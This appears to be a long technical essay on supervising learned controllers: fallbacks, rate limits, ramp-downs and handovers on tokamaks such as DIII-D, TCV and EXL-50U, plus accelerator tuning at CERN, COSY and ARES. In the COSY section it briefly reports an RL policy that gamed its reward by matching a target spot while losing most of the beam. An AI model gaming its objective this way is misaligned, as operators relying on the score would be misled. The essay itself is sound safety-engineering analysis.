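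The length of the conflict also matters. PACMAN typically runs every 20 milliseconds, and a single cycle without a command is probably harmless. But temperature and density profiles on DIII-D change over a little more than 100 milliseconds, so after five or six cycles without correction the plasma may have drifted noticeably. A conflict like this one could easily last that long, since neither controller has reached its target and both are likely to repeat their requests.

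Averaging the two requests or adding them is not clearly better. The average, 4.5 MW, may be too little to control the pressure and too much to control the waves. The sum, 9 MW, makes sense only if one request is a base amount and the other is a correction to it. PACMAN's designers suggest this arrangement as a future improvement, and the TCV tokamak has already used it. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes how one task requested a constant 0.65 MW of beam power and a second added more as the plasma approached its density limit, up to a total of 1.3 MW.

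TCV's system can also resolve real conflicts. Before the discharge, operators rank the control tasks by priority. Software called an actuator manager then divides the available heating among the tasks, and each controller has to work within its share. In the example above, a manager that prioritized calming the waves could hold the beams at 3 MW and try to maintain the pressure with another heat source. This is more useful than sending nothing, but people have to decide beforehand which goal matters more, and they may not have foreseen the situation in which the two conflict.

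### What a clamp leaves open

A clamp replaces a request outside the permitted range with the nearest value inside it. If r_k is the request at step k and u_k is the command sent, then

u_k = min(u_max, max(u_min, r_k))

The calculation involves only one step, so a clamp can't rule out a harmful sequence of permitted commands. Suppose the range is 0 to 10 MW and a faulty controller alternates between requesting 10 MW and 0 MW, switching every 100 milliseconds. Every command is within the range, but the heating changes slowly enough for the plasma to start following it, which might set off an instability that neither 0 nor 10 MW would cause if held steady.

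A rate limit restricts the change from one command to the next:

|u_k − u_(k−1)| ≤ Δ

If Δ is 0.5 MW per 20-millisecond cycle, the power can move by at most 2.5 MW in 100 milliseconds, so the faulty controller produces swings a quarter as large. Going from zero to full power takes 400 milliseconds. That is still too fast for a person to react, but it gives other software about 20 cycles to detect the fault.

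The same limit also slows necessary corrections. If the power must suddenly fall from 10 MW to 2 MW, the change takes 320 milliseconds, by which time an instability may have grown. Designers could allow power to fall faster than it rises, but a rapid fall also has risks. Van Mulders and Sauter (2026), in *On the timescales of controlled termination of tokamak plasmas*, note that a fast loss of stored energy can push the plasma inwards or outwards from its proper position.

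The right limits differ between actuators. The policy in Choi and colleagues' simulation can set beam power from 0 to 100 MW but can change it by at most 5 MW every half second, so crossing the range takes at least 10 seconds. Crossing the permitted range of plasma current, 10 to 16 million amperes, takes at least a minute. The policy trained under these limits, and its inputs include the resulting set points. Adding a tight rate limit to a policy that trained without one would be riskier, because the machine would respond more slowly than the simulator did.

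Sometimes the hardware itself limits how quickly commands take effect. According to *Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026), DIII-D's microwave mirrors turn about 5° in 100 milliseconds, so even wildly varying commands move the heating gradually. In PACMAN's controller for fast-particle waves, software sets a minimum, a maximum and a maximum rate of change for beam power.

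Neither a clamp nor a rate limit prevents a slow climb. In the example, a controller that adds 0.1 MW per cycle goes from zero to 10 MW in two seconds without breaking either limit. If the plasma becomes unstable at 8 MW, the controller reaches that power after 1.6 seconds. Preventing this requires a limit on the state of the plasma or on a running total, such as energy used. Vu and colleagues' system had both kinds. It monitored the distance to the density limit, and it would have started a shutdown if the beams had used 95% of their energy allowance of 1.3 megajoules. At full power, the whole allowance lasts one second.

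### A policy that decides and a predictor that warns

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes five experiments, which differ mainly in how much the learned part decides.

| Goal | Learned part | What turns its output into a command | Actuators | Time to run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and internal heat barriers | Reinforcement-learning policy | Conversion to individual beam powers | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
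| Avoid tearing modes | Risk predictor | Thresholds | Microwave mirror angles | 0.6 ms |
| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Risk predictor | A separate controller outside PACMAN | None directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppress fast-particle waves | Wave detector | Proportional feedback | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
| Reach target density and rotation profiles | Model of the plasma | An optimiser that takes hardware limits into account | Beam power and torque, microwave power, gas | 15 ms |

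The policy in the first row has the most direct authority. Researchers trained it in a simulator to follow a target pressure and to create internal transport barriers, regions of the plasma where heat escapes unusually slowly. It has four networks, one of which assesses the barriers and chooses which of the other three sets the microwave power and the power of two groups of beams. The controller block only translates these figures into a format the beam software accepts. Fixed limits can reduce a request, but no rule written by an engineer checks whether the request is sensible.

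The tearing-mode controller has a rule of this kind. Its network estimates the probability that a tearing mode will appear within a period chosen by the user. In the paper's example, when the estimate rises above 10%, one gyrotron (a device that generates microwaves) stops driving current in the usual broad pattern away from the plasma's centre and aims at the surface where the tearing mode would form. Above 20%, a second gyrotron does the same, and so on. A filter smooths the estimate so that one bad reading doesn't redirect a gyrotron.

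This controller is much easier to inspect than the reinforcement-learning policy. An operator can predict that a steady estimate of 15% will redirect one gyrotron, check afterwards that it did, and change the threshold for the next discharge without retraining. Records of the reinforcement-learning policy show which network was active and its estimates of the barrier's strength and width, but not why it requested a particular power. An earlier policy, which used beam power and plasma shape to avoid tearing modes, also had a risk threshold, but its designers fixed that threshold during training.

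Engineers can also test the two halves of a predictor-and-rule system separately. For the predictor of edge bursts, they can replace the network's output with an artificial signal and check that the receiving controller responds correctly. They can also check predictions against what happened. Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, trained the tearing-mode predictor on 6,050 discharges, of which 1,476 contained the relevant instability. In the dedicated experiment, it was correct for 9 of the 11 discharges (82%). Both failures came at a lower plasma current, when a different instability triggered the tearing mode. The team had withheld the magnetic signals that might have revealed that instability, because they had used such signals to label the training examples. An equivalent gap in the policy would be harder to find, since nobody can observe what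 a different heating command would have done.

As with alarms that trigger gas injection, this advantage shrinks once the predictor's output starts to change the plasma. In three of the 11 discharges, the estimated risk rose, the gyrotrons' aim changed, and no tearing mode appeared, but the same would have happened if the alarm had been false. An uncontrolled discharge under the same conditions did develop the instability, so successful avoidance is the more likely explanation, though three discharges are a small sample.

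The rule is easy to read, but the risk estimate comes from an opaque network. Farre-Kaga and colleagues examined the estimate with Shapley analysis, which divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. For the uncontrolled discharge, the analysis attributed the risk mainly to high electron temperature in the core. However, they analysed a second network that received only plasma profiles, because closely related inputs made the original network's results hard to interpret. The second network was slightly less accurate, scoring 0.82 against 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis is therefore informative about the physics but does not strictly explain the program that ran on the tokamak.

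Accounts differ on how much warning the predictor gives. The two news reports give a figure of about 200 milliseconds, while Farre-Kaga and colleagues found that most warnings in their archived data came more than 500 milliseconds ahead. They needed around 200 milliseconds to redirect the heating and affect the plasma, so the lower figure would leave almost no margin. This is a good reason to begin at 10% risk with a single gyrotron, even though doing so gives up some of the current it was driving elsewhere, because a late response may be useless.

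The case for the policy is that it can coordinate several actuators whose effects interact, where a person might not know what rule to write. Rothstein and colleagues report that the earlier policy sustained the plasma's pressure with less beam power than a comparison discharge used. That may justify giving a policy direct control on a research machine with tight limits, but the argument seems weaker where a simple rule already works.

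### When sending nothing is the wrong default

PACMAN responds to both bad inputs and conflicts by withholding a command. Its designers warn that "inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". Suppose one gyrotron has moved because the tearing risk reached 18%, and then a temperature measurement fails. The model stops, and the second gyrotron never receives the command to move, even if the risk keeps rising. Redirecting it without a fresh estimate would have reduced performance slightly, while leaving it in place could lose the plasma. Such failures may be rare enough to accept on a research tokamak. But Rothstein (2026), in *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D*, expects sensors and actuators in a pilot power plant to deteriorate under intense neutron radiation, and a controller that stops whenever an input fails might stop often there.

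If an actuator fails, the best default may be to continue with the others. DIII-D's ECHO program (Farre-Kaga et al., 2026) receives a target pattern of microwave heating and searches for the mirror angles and powers that best match it. When a gyrotron fails, ECHO counts its power as zero and recalculates the settings for the others in the next cycle. Each cycle took 50 milliseconds in the main experiments. This worked in one discharge. In another, ECHO calculated a suitable response, but a hardware error kept the mirrors from moving. ECHO also depends on getting a reasonable target. When the team lowered the magnetic field until part of the target was unreachable, the program continued to request the closest available match. The operator or another controller had to decide when to give up on a target.

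Vu and colleagues' supervisor on TCV has a wider range of responses. It can stay with the normal plan, attempt recovery, switch to a backup plan with different targets, begin a soft shutdown or trigger disruption mitigation, and it can't reverse the last two. Operators set the thresholds and can change them between discharges. DIII-D has its own conventional fault-response system. *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System* (Eidietis, 2018) reports that this system safely ended a highly unstable plasma despite simultaneous hardware faults. A PACMAN controller that lost its inputs could perhaps hand control to this system, which would be safer than stopping its output.

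PACMAN's designers propose a controlled ramp-down as one future default. This would gradually reduce the plasma's current and energy until a disruption would do little harm. PACMAN would have to request the ramp-down from another part of the plasma control system, because the actuators it can command include heating, gas and shape targets but not the plasma current.

A ramp-down also takes time. Van Mulders and Sauter estimate how much by treating the plasma as an electrical circuit, with a characteristic time

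τ = L_i / R

where L_i is the inductance associated with the magnetic field inside the plasma and R is the plasma's resistance. If the voltage at the plasma's edge is zero and both quantities stay constant, the current decays as e^(−t/τ). In their simulations, reducing the current steadily to 20% of its starting value over a time τ avoided the worst distortions of the current profile. That time was 0.033 seconds for TCV, 2.87 for JET, 63 for ITER and 167 for DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant. A faster ramp-down of an otherwise unchanged plasma requires a reversed voltage, and a broad layer of current then flows the wrong way. Shrinking the plasma during the ramp-down may allow a quicker finish. On the other hand, the simulations leave out the extra time needed to bring a burning plasma's fusion reactions to an end.

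Much of the control system has to keep working during a ramp-down. The density must fall quickly enough as the current drops, or the plasma will hit its density limit. The plasma must also become less tall in cross-section so that the controller can still hold its vertical position. In a large machine, some heating must continue, or radiation may cool the plasma too quickly. A ramp-down may therefore need the sensor or heating source whose failure triggered it, so a laboratory would probably have to prepare several versions for different faults.

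Ramping down a plasma can itself cause a disruption. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* that most disruptions in JET's record-setting high-performance campaign happened during termination. They trained a model on 311 past TCV ramp-downs and used reinforcement learning to design new ones within set limits on density, vertical instability and other quantities. Staff then programmed these plans into TCV by hand, so people could examine the whole plan beforehand and the learned program had no authority during the discharge.

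One of these plans still ended in a vertical displacement event, because a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the plasma much less stable. After the team added such errors to the training simulations, all four ramp-downs on the final day brought the current below its target before the plasma ended. Two of them started from a current 20% higher than before. These results are encouraging, but the ramp-downs began from planned conditions, and a default action has to work from whatever state the plasma is in when the fault occurs.

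Finally, the ramp-down has to begin early enough. Vu and colleagues deliberately pushed a TCV plasma towards its density limit, with a soft shutdown prepared. As the limit approached, the supervisor stopped increasing the gas and requested full heating, but the plasma disrupted before reaching the threshold for the shutdown. An earlier threshold might have prevented the disruption, though earlier thresholds usually cause more false alarms. ITER would need an even earlier threshold, because the plasma must remain controllable for about a minute after the decision to stop.

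## Passing control of a plasma to a learned controller and back

A ramp-down wastes the rest of the discharge if the tokamak's conventional controller could still hold the plasma. A handover passes command of a set of actuators from one controller to another, and the takeover window is the part of a discharge when the learned controller has command. Each window starts with a handover to the learned controller and ends with a handover back, unless the discharge ends first. Researchers have described the first handover much more fully than the second.

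### Scheduled, ordered and automatic handovers

In a scheduled handover, the plasma control system switches controllers at a time chosen before the discharge. This is the easiest kind of handover to train for, because designers can look up the plasma's state at that time in earlier discharges and start the simulated training runs from similar states.

A handover set only by time ignores the state of the plasma. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026) describes a policy that took control 1.5 seconds into the discharge on DIII-D. In one of its two discharges, the policy had to bring the electron temperature to a target profile, and the temperature was already rising sharply when it started. A laboratory could also require the plasma to be in an acceptable state at the handover time, for example within a centimetre of its intended position, and keep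 the conventional controller in control if it isn't.

In an operator-ordered handover, a person orders the switch while the machine is running. The operator has to know which controller is active, and the plasma has to stay controllable until the order takes effect. This may be feasible for quantities that change slowly. The DIII-D policy had a control window of 2.5 seconds, so an alert operator might just have time to notice a persistent error in the temperature profile and end the window early.

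An automatic handover happens when a measurement crosses a limit, an input fails or the policy misses a deadline. Only this kind is fast enough for vertical instability, but it needs a signal that distinguishes a failing policy from a difficult plasma, and a second controller that is ready to act. PACMAN's default of sending no command does not count as a handover, because nothing guarantees that another controller will take over.

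A handover can also be partial. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a policy control of the central coil and five pairs of outer coils to regulate the plasma's current and position. The network ran too slowly for the fast vertical loop, so the usual PID controller kept the coils that stop the plasma from moving up or down. The policy controlled its coils for up to 650 milliseconds. If it had failed, the current and radial position could have drifted, but the PID controller would still have been countering the fastest instability.

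### Why an operator can't catch a vertical displacement

Take a growth rate of 200 per second, less than half the rate in the MAST-U-like simulation described earlier, and suppose that control fails when the plasma is 5 millimetres from its target. After 20 milliseconds the displacement is

z = 5 mm × e^(200 × 0.020) = 5 mm × e⁴ ≈ 273 mm

or about 27 centimetres. The plasma would pass 5 centimetres, the point at which the EXL-50U simulator ended an attempt, after only 11.5 milliseconds. The formula becomes inaccurate at large displacements, but by then the plasma is probably lost.

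Better displays or more attentive operators would not help, because even a quick human reaction takes about a quarter of a second, and in that time an uncontrolled displacement would grow by a factor of e⁵⁰. For the plasma to be only 5 centimetres off target when the operator pressed a button, it would have to start about 10⁻²³ metres off, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus.

Learned policies have handled magnetic control in three trials on real tokamaks. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) used TCV (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used DIII-D, and Xing and colleagues used EXL-50U.

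| Tokamak | What the policy commanded | Length of the window | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | All 19 control coils | About 0.9 s in the basic test | The policy's own ramp-down |
| DIII-D | 18 shaping coils | 0.5 s, later 3 s | The end of the discharge, in shot 201382 |
| EXL-50U | The vertical-stabilisation coil | 0.2 s in shot 20177 | A scheduled return to the standard system |

None of the three papers describes a signal that would have ended the window early, or reports whether an operator could have ended it. The laboratories may have had such arrangements without reporting them, but the published accounts don't show what would have happened if a policy had started to lose control of the plasma halfway through.

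### TCV: one policy for every coil

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained the TCV policies in simulation and ran them on the tokamak without further adjustment. Each discharge began under TCV's conventional controller, which formed the plasma and held its position and current. In the basic test, the policy took over at 0.0872 seconds. It read 34 magnetic flux loops, 38 field probes and the currents in the coils, and set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. A single network replaced the usual separate control loops, including the one for vertical stability.

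The policy steadied the plasma current at 110,000 amperes, raised it to 150,000, stretched the plasma and moved it vertically by 10 centimetres. It also created an X-point, a place where the magnetic field forms a cross and guides escaping particles towards a chosen part of the wall. Finally, it returned the plasma to its condition at the handover and reduced the current to 70,000 amperes for a safe shutdown.

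The team considered it reasonable to keep the current within 5,000 amperes of its target and the shape within 2 centimetres. In the basic test, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were 620 amperes and 0.75 centimetres. In four more demanding configurations, the shape error was between 0.65 and 1.6 centimetres. These are good results, but the basic test was scored only from 0.1 seconds, about 13 milliseconds after the handover, so its errors exclude the transition.

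In the basic test, stretching the plasma raised the growth rate of its vertical instability to 150 per second. Another plasma, 1.9 times as tall as it was wide, had a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. At that rate, a displacement doubles every half millisecond, or every five controller steps. The policy kept this plasma stable, but a fallback would have had to act within a few steps of a failure.

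Degrave and colleagues set the schedule of targets before the discharge and compiled it with the policy into a single program, so operators could not change the targets once the discharge began. An automated benchmark checked that the program always finished within the 50 microseconds available to it. The team first ran the policy without heating the plasma, which showed that the result was repeatable. They then ran the same policy and targets in a plasma heated by beams of fast atoms, where the heating acted as a disturbance.

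The team also prepared the policy for the moments just after it took control. They started every simulated attempt from a plasma state they had reconstructed from an earlier discharge at the scheduled handover time. For experiments with "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel at once, they changed the simulated starting state to match.

The conventional controller had not been prepared in the same way to take the plasma back. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably stabilise droplets, but only after a lot of work on coil programmes, real-time estimates and tuning. TCV's usual controller was therefore presumably not a usable fallback during the 200-millisecond droplet experiment. A conventional controller becomes less useful as a safeguard as the learned policy becomes able to do more things that the conventional controller can't.

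The basic test offered a better opportunity to switch back, because near the end the policy had returned the plasma to the condition in which the conventional controller had been holding it. But the policy stayed in control during the ramp-down. Degrave and colleagues don't report testing a switch back to the conventional controller, or what happened after the current reached 70,000 amperes.

During training, the simulator stopped an attempt and gave a large penalty if the plasma or coils crossed certain limits. This taught the policy to stay away from those limits, but the stopping rule did not run on TCV as a safeguard. Degrave and colleagues say their policies are not guaranteed to avoid disruptions, and they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock for a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey,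 Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the next round of work on TCV, which aimed to improve accuracy and shorten training.

### DIII-D: testing at the end of other groups' discharges

The DIII-D trial handled risk differently. Next Step Fusion, a Luxembourg company, worked with the University of California San Diego and General Atomics on a module that let a policy override the standard control algorithm partway through a discharge. Other groups could run their experiments first, and the policy then took over for the end of the discharge. If it lost control of the plasma, the other group would already have most of its data, but a disruption at that stage could still damage the wall.

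DIII-D normally uses two magnetic control loops. One reconstructs the plasma's shape and adjusts 18 shaping coils 4,000 times a second, while the other corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. The control system adds their commands together. The policy replaced the slower loop, and the team could leave the faster one running or switch it off.

The experimenters kept the fast vertical loop on for the first test, shot 201381. In the next discharge, shot 201382, they extended the learned controller's window from 0.5 seconds to 3 seconds, three times as long as any attempt in training. They switched off the fast vertical loop one second after the handover, according to *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, a conference paper by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues. Control was no worse afterwards and stayed steady until the discharge ended.

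Removing one safeguard at a time is a sensible way to extend a policy's authority. The first second also served as a comparison for the next two, because both periods used the same policy in the same discharge. However, this was only one discharge, and neither paper says whether anything would have switched the fast loop back on if the plasma had begun to move.

The policy made a different error in shot 201382. It held the plasma's centre at the target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The heating was stronger than in the reference discharge used for training, so the plasma's pressure was higher. The policy also drove about 15% less total current through the shaping coils. Together, the higher pressure and lower current let the plasma expand.

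The error was visible only in the gap between the plasma and the wall, so an operator or program that monitored only the plasma's centre would have missed it. A rule for ending the window would therefore need a limit on that gap as well. Subbotin and colleagues don't say how small the gap became or whether the control system had such a limit. Applying one would require a separate estimate of the plasma's edge, because the policy works directly from raw magnetic signals and doesn't calculate a shape.

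The team then trained two new policies with a different treatment of plasma pressure. These kept the edge within 1.5 centimetres of its target and the centre within 1 centimetre, and changes in heating no longer visibly moved the centre. Across 11 discharges with the same target, the centre was usually within 0.7 centimetres. The vertical position of the X-point was still off by up to 4 centimetres.

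The team took these figures from the last 100 milliseconds of the policy's control to exclude transient effects. That is reasonable for measuring steady accuracy, but a bad handover would show up in the transient. The retrained policies controlled the plasma better once it had settled, but the 11-discharge statistics don't show whether they took over more smoothly.

In shot 201382 the policy stayed in control until the discharge ended, so the standard controller never had to resume. Its ability to do so depended partly on whether the reconstruction of the plasma's shape, which it needs, kept running in the background. If so, it could have resumed almost at once. If not, it would have had to wait 1 to 2 milliseconds, the time codes of this kind take per calculation, when a delay would do the most harm. Neither paper reports whether the reconstruction kept running.

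Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any plasma conditions outside the known range covered in training as a failure and activate its protection. This rule would be easy to explain, and people could approve the range in advance. But it would stop some policies that are still controlling the plasma. One of the original DIII-D policies was trained for a plasma with only short bursts of 2 megawatts of beam heating, yet it controlled one with a continuous 7.5 megawatts. The shape was less accurate until the beams switched off, but the policy did not lose the plasma. A strict rule might have ended the policy's control for no benefit.

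In a follow-up on DIII-D, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one reason for handing control back, which is missing sensors. They trained a policy in simulation, hiding a random set of about 30% of the magnetic sensors in each attempt. The policy could work with many different sets of sensors, without a backup controller or any logic for switching between modes. It then followed changing shape targets in two real discharges.

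Tolerance of missing sensors is useful if a few are already broken, but it doesn't replace a fallback. An inspection before each discharge determined the set of missing sensors, which stayed the same throughout, and the team leaves changes during a discharge to future work. Tolerance of missing sensors also doesn't help if the policy itself behaves badly. DIII-D's standard controller is a good one to keep available because, in a separate simulator, it held the shape more accurately than the policy in all three comparisons, by between about 0.7 and 2.6 centimetres.

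### EXL-50U: a return to the standard controller

On EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues gave their policy control of the vertical-stabilisation coil in more than ten discharges, each time within a preset window. The standard system had control before each window and resumed it afterwards. Xing and colleagues report stable control inside the windows, without adjusting the policy between discharges.

Seven of these discharges were used to compare the standard PID controller, from 450 to 550 milliseconds, with the policy, from 550 to 650 milliseconds. Under both, the plasma's average distance from its target was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The policy used a lower root-mean-square coil voltage in all seven. If each controller were equally likely to use the lower voltage, the policy would do so in all seven with a probability of 1 in 128, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

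The order of the windows is a more serious problem, because the PID controller always ran first. If the plasma tended to become calmer during those 200 milliseconds, any controller in the second window would have needed less voltage. Xing and colleagues chose adjacent windows to keep the conditions similar, and acknowledge that this was not a simultaneous test. They could have measured the effect of the order by using the PID controller in both windows of some discharges, or by running the policy first in others. They also don't explain why they chose these seven discharges from the larger set.

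Their simulations avoid the problem of order because each controller faced the same simulated plasma. In one comparison, the policy used about a third less voltage than the PID controller, but its error score, which gave more weight to later errors, was about twice as high. With an added correction for accumulated error, the policy had a lower error score than the PID controller and still used about 15% less voltage. The saving on the real machine is therefore plausible, but seven pairs of windows in a fixed order can't show how large it is. The comparison includes the policy's first moments in control, unlike the DIII-D statistics.

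The comparison stops at 650 milliseconds, just before the policy's performance got worse in shot 20177. The frozen policy controlled the plasma until 750 milliseconds in that discharge. For the first half of its time in control, the plasma current was nearly constant and the plasma stayed close to the midplane. Then the current began to ramp down, and the plasma drifted away from its target and its oscillations grew.

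Xing and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the training model and the changing plasma. For oversight, it matters just as much that the policy stayed in control during a phase it handled badly, because its window was set to end at a fixed time regardless of changes in the plasma. A rule that ended the window when the current fell by, for example, 5% would have returned control to the standard controller near the start of the trouble. It isn't clear that the standard controller would have done better, since the paper gives no matching ramp-down under PID control.

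When the window ended, the standard controller took over a plasma that was already drifting and oscillating, and which then made large vertical movements. Xing and colleagues exclude these movements from the period for which they claim control. That is fair for measuring the policy's accuracy but less fair for judging the handover, because the policy had command during the 100 milliseconds in which the plasma's condition got worse. They don't report how far the plasma moved, whether the standard controller recovered it or whether the discharge disrupted.

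The policy may not have caused the later motion, since the falling current could have made the plasma hard for any controller to hold. In shot 19727 the team tested a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller whose settings come from a mathematical model and balance accuracy against effort. It had command from 200 to 800 milliseconds and held the plasma around its target after an initial disturbance. The plasma moved away after that window too, so returning control can evidently be difficult even when neither controller is learned.

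The switch itself can also disturb the plasma. EXL-50U's PID controller works incrementally, which means that each command is a correction to the previous one:

u_k = u_(k−1) − Δu_k

The correction Δu_k depends on the latest position error and the two before it. Suppose the PID controller last commanded +60 volts before the takeover, and the policy's final command is −40 volts. If the PID controller resumes from +60 volts, the voltage jumps by about 100 volts, more than a quarter of the full range from −180 to +180. If it starts from −40 volts, with up-to-date errors, there is no jump, and engineers call this a bumpless transfer. Xing and colleagues don't say how their system restarts the PID controller, so a jump might have contributed to the movement in shot 20177.

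### Taking control back before it is too late

An automatic return needs a threshold low enough for the old controller to recover the plasma. Let z_max be the largest displacement from which it can do so, and d the delay between crossing the threshold and the first effective correction. Since the displacement keeps growing during the delay, the threshold has to satisfy

z_threshold < z_max · e^(−γd)

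Suppose the old controller can recover a displacement of 5 centimetres and takes 5 milliseconds to act. At a growth rate of 200 per second, the threshold must be below 1.8 centimetres. At 450 per second, it falls to about half a centimetre. At 1,400 per second, as in TCV's tallest plasma, it must be below 0.05 millimetres, which is too small to be useful because ordinary motion and measurement noise would constantly cross it. Cutting the delay to 1 millisecond raises that last threshold to 1.2 centimetres.

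A fast fallback controller must therefore already be running when it is needed. While the learned policy is in control, the fallback should read the sensors, calculate commands without sending them, and track the voltages the policy applies. This takes computing time, and on TCV the control algorithm could use only half of each 0.1-millisecond cycle, so a standby controller might have needed a separate processor.

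Displacement alone may still be a poor signal. On EXL-50U, the standard PID controller commonly leaves vertical oscillations of around 5 centimetres in plasmas with an X-point. A threshold of 1.8 centimetres would repeatedly trigger a handover from a policy that was doing no worse than the controller replacing it. A better rule might combine displacement with speed, or act only if the plasma keeps moving away while the coil is already pushing hard against it. Any such rule will sometimes end a period of learned control that was going well, but this does much less harm than triggering gas injection by mistake, provided the standard controller can carry on with the discharge.

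Designers can make a planned handover gentler by blending the two controllers. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, a neural network on TCV calculates target currents for the shaping coils from the desired shape. In shot 87970, the control system blended from preprogrammed targets to the network's targets over 25 milliseconds, starting at 0.175 seconds. At a growth rate of 200 per second, an uncontrolled displacement would grow almost 150-fold in that time. The slow blend was possible because conventional controllers kept regulating the plasma's position and the coil currents underneath. A policy that commands every coil directly has no such controllers beneath it, so an emergency return would have to be much more abrupt.

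The same discharge shows how an automatic response can fail even when the controller works as intended. The team had programmed an early ramp-down in case the central coil, which drives the plasma current, was running out of capacity. When the alarm went off, the control system began to reduce the plasma's current and height in a controlled way. But TCV's disruption interlock responded to the rapid fall in current as if the plasma were already disrupting, and disabled hardware, which caused a real disruption.

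The paper attributes this problem to integration with older equipment, not to a fault in the new controller. That diagnosis is reasonable, but the problem is not minor. A fallback is most likely to make sudden changes, and those changes can resemble the failure it is meant to prevent. Testing the controller and the interlock separately might not reveal the conflict.

The paper suggests either changing the interlock's thresholds to allow faster intentional ramp-downs, or coordinating planned changes with the protection system in advance. Higher thresholds could delay the response to a real disruption. Coordination could make the interlock less independent, since a faulty controller might also signal that a fall in current is intentional. It would be safer for people to approve a few ramp-downs beforehand and for the interlock to check independently that the current is following one of them.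 If there is enough time, it is even simpler to ramp down too slowly to trigger the interlock.

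## Accelerator tuning that an operator can follow

Much of the tuning at an accelerator happens slowly enough for people to follow. The operator or program changes the current in some magnets, or the strength and timing of the field in a radio-frequency cavity, waits for the machine to settle, measures the beam and decides what to change next. A step typically takes seconds and a whole job takes minutes or hours, so an operator can watch each change, stop the program and restore the old settings. A policy that holds a plasma's vertical position acts too fast for this, as do some accelerator loops, such as the one that damps beam oscillations at KARA.

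### Advice, supervised loops and unattended tuning

An advisory program proposes a setting, and a person decides whether to enter it. In a supervised closed loop, the program changes the settings itself, but an operator starts it, watches the beam and can stop it. In unattended tuning, the program monitors the beam and starts correcting it on its own, and people learn about the corrections from a display, an alert or a log.

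Bad advice has no effect until an operator accepts it, although a busy operator may stop checking after many good suggestions. In a supervised loop, a bad change reaches the beam, but usually only for a few steps. An unattended program could spoil the beam for hours if its measurement of beam quality were wrong, because that measurement also determines whether it acts.

The same algorithm can be used in every mode. At CERN's Proton Synchrotron (PS), a ring that prepares beams for the LHC, operators ran a set of neural networks as an on-demand script from 2023. In March 2025, the same networks became an unattended controller (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*).

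### Learning with the beam on

CERN's first trials of reinforcement learning let the program practise on the accelerator. In 2019, a program learned to steer the beam horizontally in LINAC4, a linear accelerator that joined the LHC's chain the following year. According to *Accelerators on autopilot* (Kain, 2025), its early attempts sometimes made the beam's path worse. After about 300 attempts, or 30 minutes of beam time, its typical error was below the goal of 1 millimetre. Attempts took about six seconds on average, so an operator could have seen the bad ones as they happened.

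The steering trial at AWAKE took about as long. Kain (2023) later described a method for the same beamline that needs far fewer attempts. It uses a statistical model of how the beam responds to ten settings. The model also takes time as an input, so that it can adjust as the machine changes.

The LINAC4 and AWAKE trials were possible partly because the machines could tolerate some bad steering. The later trials at COSY, ARES and the PS used controllers trained in simulation instead of on the machine.

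### COSY: an operator's accuracy in a third of the time

COSY is a storage ring in Jülich, Germany. A 94-metre line carries particles to it from a smaller accelerator whose beam drifts, so operators must keep retuning the line by hand. Awal, Hetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to adjust the seven steering magnets and four focusing magnets in the line's last section. A camera and a fluorescent screen at the injection point showed the beam's position and width. The operator chose targets for both, and the policy adjusted the magnets to reach them.

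The team limited the magnets to 70% of their maximum current in either direction and each change to 15%. On the real machine, the policy had 16 steps per task. Each step took six seconds, so an attempt lasted about a minute and a half.

The policy had trained only in simulation, with a different incoming beam and different magnet errors in each attempt. On the real beamline its average error was 0.19 millimetres in position and 0.7 millimetres in width, and no beam was lost on the way. The width error is fairly large compared with the target widths of 2 to 5 millimetres.

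When the policy was compared with a human operator, both used only the steering magnets. They reached similar accuracy, but the policy finished the tasks in about 17 minutes, while the operator needed about an hour. The time saved is useful, but only one operator took part and the task was narrow. The goal was a spot on a screen, whereas COSY's operators normally try to maximise the current stored in the ring. The screen doesn't show the angle at which the beam arrives, so a beam could match its target and still enter the ring badly.

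An early version of the reward scored only how well the beam matched its target, and the program learned to match the target while losing some or most of the beam. Awal and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the match score by a measure of how much of the beam got through. The choice of display matters here because an operator watching only the screen might have approved of the earlier behaviour, while a reading of the beam current would have shown the loss at once.

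### ARES: a trained policy against Bayesian optimisation

In *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning*, Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared a policy trained in simulation with Bayesian optimisation, which started each task with no prior knowledge. The task was to focus and steer an electron beam with five magnets at ARES, a research accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. They ran the two methods back to back on 22 target beams, on nine days over almost three months.

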